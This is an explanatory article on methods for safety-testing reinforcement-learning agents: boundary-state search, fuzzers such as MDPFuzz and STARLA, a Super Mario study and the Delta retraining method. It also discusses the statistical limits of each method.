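In the delivery example, suppose the search tries "short" first. With probability 0.1 the robot slides and crashes. The search abandons the crash c and the slide b, returns to the depot, tries "short" again and eventually reaches g. It correctly records the depot as a boundary state. But with probability 0.9 the first attempt succeeds, and the search stops without finding any boundary state.

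The method is therefore most useful where danger depends more on the action than on chance, as in a video game where the same jump into the same gap nearly always fails. In a more random environment, the tester can go back along the finished reference trace and repeat every action.

### Two weak points of the search

The number of repetitions in step 1 depends on the smallest transition probability p and the desired confidence c:

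repetitions = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9 this gives 22 repetitions. The formula ensures a probability of at least c only for seeing one given next state, although Tappler and colleagues state that it does so for seeing all possible next states. If an action has ten equally likely next states, 22 repetitions reveal all ten only about 30% of the time. The tester needs 44 repetitions to raise this to 90%.

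The same problem arises along a path. If the search has to observe 20 rare transitions, each with probability 0.1, 22 repetitions per action reveal all of them with probability 0.13. Dividing 1 − c by the number of rare transitions before applying the formula corrects this and raises the number of repetitions per action to 51. The tester also has to know p or a lower bound on it.

The other weak point concerns the abandoned states. The paper treats every recorded boundary state as a true one, which requires a bad neighbour, from which every policy leads to a violation. But the search abandons a state whenever it finds no new way to the goal, and this can happen in a harmless place:

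- **The only way on leads back.** If the far end of the long road were closed, s1 would offer only "back". The search has already visited the depot, so it would abandon s1, although a robot there is in no danger.
- **The state is a harmless dead end.** A robot locked in a yard can't deliver, but it can't crash either.
- **The search missed an escape.** Suppose braking saved a sliding robot 1% of the time. A tester who wrongly assumed p = 0.1 would use 22 repetitions and miss the escape about 80% of the time.

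An agent may also have actions that the search did not use. A state that is inescapable for a character that can only run and jump to the right may be easy to escape for one that can also turn around.

These errors waste tests but don't create false failures, because a test fails only if the agent enters an actual unsafe state.

### Test suites, passes and failures

A test case replays part of the reference trace to bring the agent close to a violating state, then lets the agent act. There are three kinds of test suite. The simple suite stops the replay at each boundary state. The interval suite also stops it at every step within a chosen number of steps before or after each boundary state. The action-coverage suite starts k steps before each boundary state and tries every sequence of k actions. With five actions and k = 2, that makes 25 tests per boundary state.

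After the replay, the agent chooses the next l actions. The test fails if the agent enters an unsafe state within those l steps, and otherwise passes. A test is invalid if the replay consistently ends in a terminal state. The tester repeats each test and reports the share of failures.

Suppose the reference trace follows the long road and s1 is a recorded boundary state. The simple test replays "long" and then hands control to the agent. If the agent drives carefully and l is at least 2, the test fails with probability 0.02. With l = 1, the robot is still sliding when the test ends, so the test passes. Tappler and colleagues recommend making l much larger than the length of the shortest path to an unsafe state.

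Interval tests always start on the reference trace, from which the search reached the goal, so the agent has a chance of avoiding a violation. Action-coverage tests can start in states where a violation is unavoidable. For s1 and k = 1, the action-coverage suite also replays "short" from the depot. In 10% of repetitions, the robot then starts its test in the slide b and crashes whatever its policy. The rule for invalid tests doesn't remove these repetitions because b isn't terminal. To exclude such failures, a tester can check whether any other policy avoids a violation from the same state.

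### The Super Mario study

Tappler and colleagues tested deep Q-learning agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. One agent could only run fast and jump to the right. A "basic" agent could also run slowly in both directions. A third, "right-complex", had the most actions; it couldn't run left but could press up and down. The search used only the simplest agent's two moves and took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken several days on a cluster.

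Each test had 10 repetitions and a length of l = 40 steps. After 80,000 training episodes, the right-complex agent failed about 38% of the simple suite, and the two-move agent, which was the safest, failed 10%. Every suite found violations in every agent. Failures were least common at the early boundary states, which the agents had met most often in training. The interval suite also exposed faults near two boundary states where the simple suite had found none.

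Ten repetitions of a test give only a rough estimate of how often an agent fails it. If an agent fails a test 10% of the time, all ten repetitions pass with probability 0.35. In an additional experiment, a failure occurred at one boundary state under the simple suite but not under the interval suite, although the interval suite contains the same test.

The study also examined whether high reward implies safety. Across all agents, suites and four stages of training, the correlation between failure frequency and average reward was −0.7, so reward accounts for about half of the variation in failures. Part of this correlation follows from the set-up, because losing a life deducted 25 points and ended the agent's chance to earn more.

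Reward gave mixed results as a proxy for safety. After 80,000 episodes, the agent with the highest reward was also the safest, but it still failed one test in ten. After 20,000 episodes, the safest agent had the lowest reward, so a designer who selected by reward would have rejected it. The paper suggests that the penalty for losing a life may have been too weak for the right-complex agent. Agents trained under an alternative reward scheme, which made the same penalty larger relative to the other rewards, had more failures in all but one comparison. They had also learned the task less well, so these comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect.

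On the game's second level, even the safest agent failed almost every time at several boundary states. The search had found a way past these states, so the failures were avoidable.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) explains why high reward can hide a violation. For example, a car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner. With a crash penalty of only 5, the delivery robot has the same incentive to take the short road.

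### Searching with the agent's own failures

Boundary-state suites don't depend on the agent, so a tester can reuse them for every new policy. Other methods adapt the search to the agent under test. *Gimitest* (2026) describes the purpose of these methods as finding inputs, such as starting states or environment settings, on which the agent fails.

Zolfagharian and colleagues use a genetic algorithm called STARLA, which starts with recorded episodes, splices pairs of them at states the agent rates almost identically, and makes small random changes. It favours episodes with low reward, uncertain decisions or a high predicted chance of a violation. Finally, it replays the most suspicious episodes to check whether the agent would act that way.

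With a budget of 5,441 episodes on Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, STARLA found 2,367 violations on average and random testing found 1,789. On Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, it found 466 against 390. These agents were easy to break, since a third of the random Cart-Pole episodes contained a violation, so the results are weak evidence of how well STARLA finds rare failures. Some of the violations are also partly hypothetical, because when the agent deviated from an episode during the replay, the researchers showed it the recorded state instead of its actual state.

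Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, feeds a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the input is usually the starting state. Pang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, introduced the first such tool that needs no access to the agent's internals. It works in a loop:

1. Pick a starting state from a pool, preferring those where a small change has a large effect on reward.
2. Alter it slightly and run the agent.
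3. If the agent enters a dangerous state, save the starting state as a failure.
4. Otherwise, return the altered state to the pool if it led to less reward or to an unfamiliar sequence of states.

In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found more than 80 failures in each agent tested. However, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the pool filled with the final states of earlier runs instead of their starting states. They rebuilt the tool and tested it on seven tasks. In most cases, a simpler version that ignored unfamiliar sequences found more failures than the full version.

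### Five fuzzers and a random baseline

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing. They chose agents that rarely failed from random starting states, with failure rates of 1.1% on MountainCar, 1.6% on BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and 7.2% on the driving simulator CARLA. Every method had 12 hours per task, and the results are averages over five repetitions.

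A failure counted only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task from the same start. This check excludes the unavoidable failures that action-coverage tests can include, because a state from which another policy succeeds can't be bad.

The table gives the number of distinct failures and, in brackets, their share of all test cases:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
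|---|---|---|---|
| random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

Speed explains much of the ranking. On BipedalWalker, random testing completed about 445,000 runs in 12 hours. SeqDivFuzz completed about 7,400, because it takes time to compare each run with earlier ones and it stopped early when it ran out of starting states. Random testing came second on two tasks, although many earlier studies left it out. MDPFuzz's lead on CARLA is uncertain because its counts varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average.

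The counts include failures that are not violations in the sense of a non-accepting terminal state. On MountainCar, a "crash" means that the car failed to reach the hilltop within 200 steps. On CARLA, the label covers both collisions and late arrivals, so a car that never hit anything could still count as a crash. BipedalWalker is the only environment where every failure involves a fall.

A fuzzer can also find many failures that are nearly identical. The failures that MDPFuzz found on CARLA fell into two groups of similar behaviour, while those from G-Model, a slower method that generates unusual situations, fell into about ten. Different fuzzers found failures from almost entirely different starting states. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend combining a fast fuzzer with one that seeks variety.

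They also retrained the BipedalWalker agent on the failures from each fuzzer and tested it again. After training on failures from QDFuzz, which searches for varied behaviour, QDFuzz itself found 41.5% fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. SeqDivFuzz was the only fuzzer whose failures, when used for training, reduced the counts for all six methods, by between 2% and 79.5%.

### Testing an agent against a copy of its own experience

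In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose Delta, a method that reuses the data from a safety test. First, CureFuzz searches for failures in the tested agent for two hours, favouring unfamiliar states. Delta trains a second agent, the challenger, only on the runs recorded during this search. It then starts both agents from the same states and reports every case in which the challenger earns more reward. They call this self-referential because the standard of comparison comes from the tested agent's own behaviour.

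Delta found about 2,518 such cases per task on average. The researchers then retrained the original agent on the challenger's better runs, replayed the known failures and ran CureFuzz again:

| Task | Success in 100 ordinary episodes | Failures found by fuzzing | Known failures left after retraining | Failures in a new fuzzing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 97% | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 99% | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
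| Acrobot | 93% | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper | 97% | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 95% | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

(On MountainCar and Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, "failure" again means slow or incomplete runs.)

The last two columns show why a tester shouldn't judge a retrained agent by how it handles its old failures. After retraining, Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, failed only 5.6 of the known cases, but the new search found 105 failures. Retraining still helped, since the new search found fewer failures than the first in every task.

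Delta compares rewards, so it has the same weakness as any method that uses reward as a proxy for safety. With the same low crash penalty, Delta would report a fault in a robot that drives carefully on the long road, and retraining would teach it to take the icy road.

In random environments, even a large penalty for crashing may not prevent a test from reporting a fault in a careful robot. He et al. run each agent five times from the same state and compare the two sets of rewards with a rank-based statistical test. The challenger's five runs on the short road contain no crash 59% of the time. It then gets a higher reward than the careful robot in every run, and the test reports a fault in the careful robot whatever the size of the penalty.

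### What a passed suite establishes

If an agent passes all ten repetitions of one test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability in that test is 0.26. Suppose a suite has twelve boundary states, the agent passes ten repetitions at each, and its ordinary runs go through all twelve. The bound on the total probability of a violation along that route is also 0.26, the same as after ten clean runs of the whole route. Lowering it to 0.05 takes 59 repetitions without a failure at each boundary state.

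The suite is therefore useful mainly for states that ordinary runs rarely reach, where it can expose a fault that thousands of normal episodes would miss. It does not save testing effort for states that the agent visits in every run.

The bound also applies only to the route tested. If the reference trace follows the short road, the suite never places the robot in s1, so passing does not show how it drives on the long road. Using several reference traces or several agents reduces this gap. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that suites built from multiple policies exposed more weaknesses than suites built from one.

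A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If another policy could have avoided the violation, a single failure proves that the agent doesn't always act safely from that state, though not that it would ever get there by itself. For example, a robot that waits at the depot forever has a violation probability of 0, but if a test places it in s1 and it drives carefully from there, it fails 2% of the time. This matters only if something else, such as a worker moving the robot, could put it in s1 after deployment.
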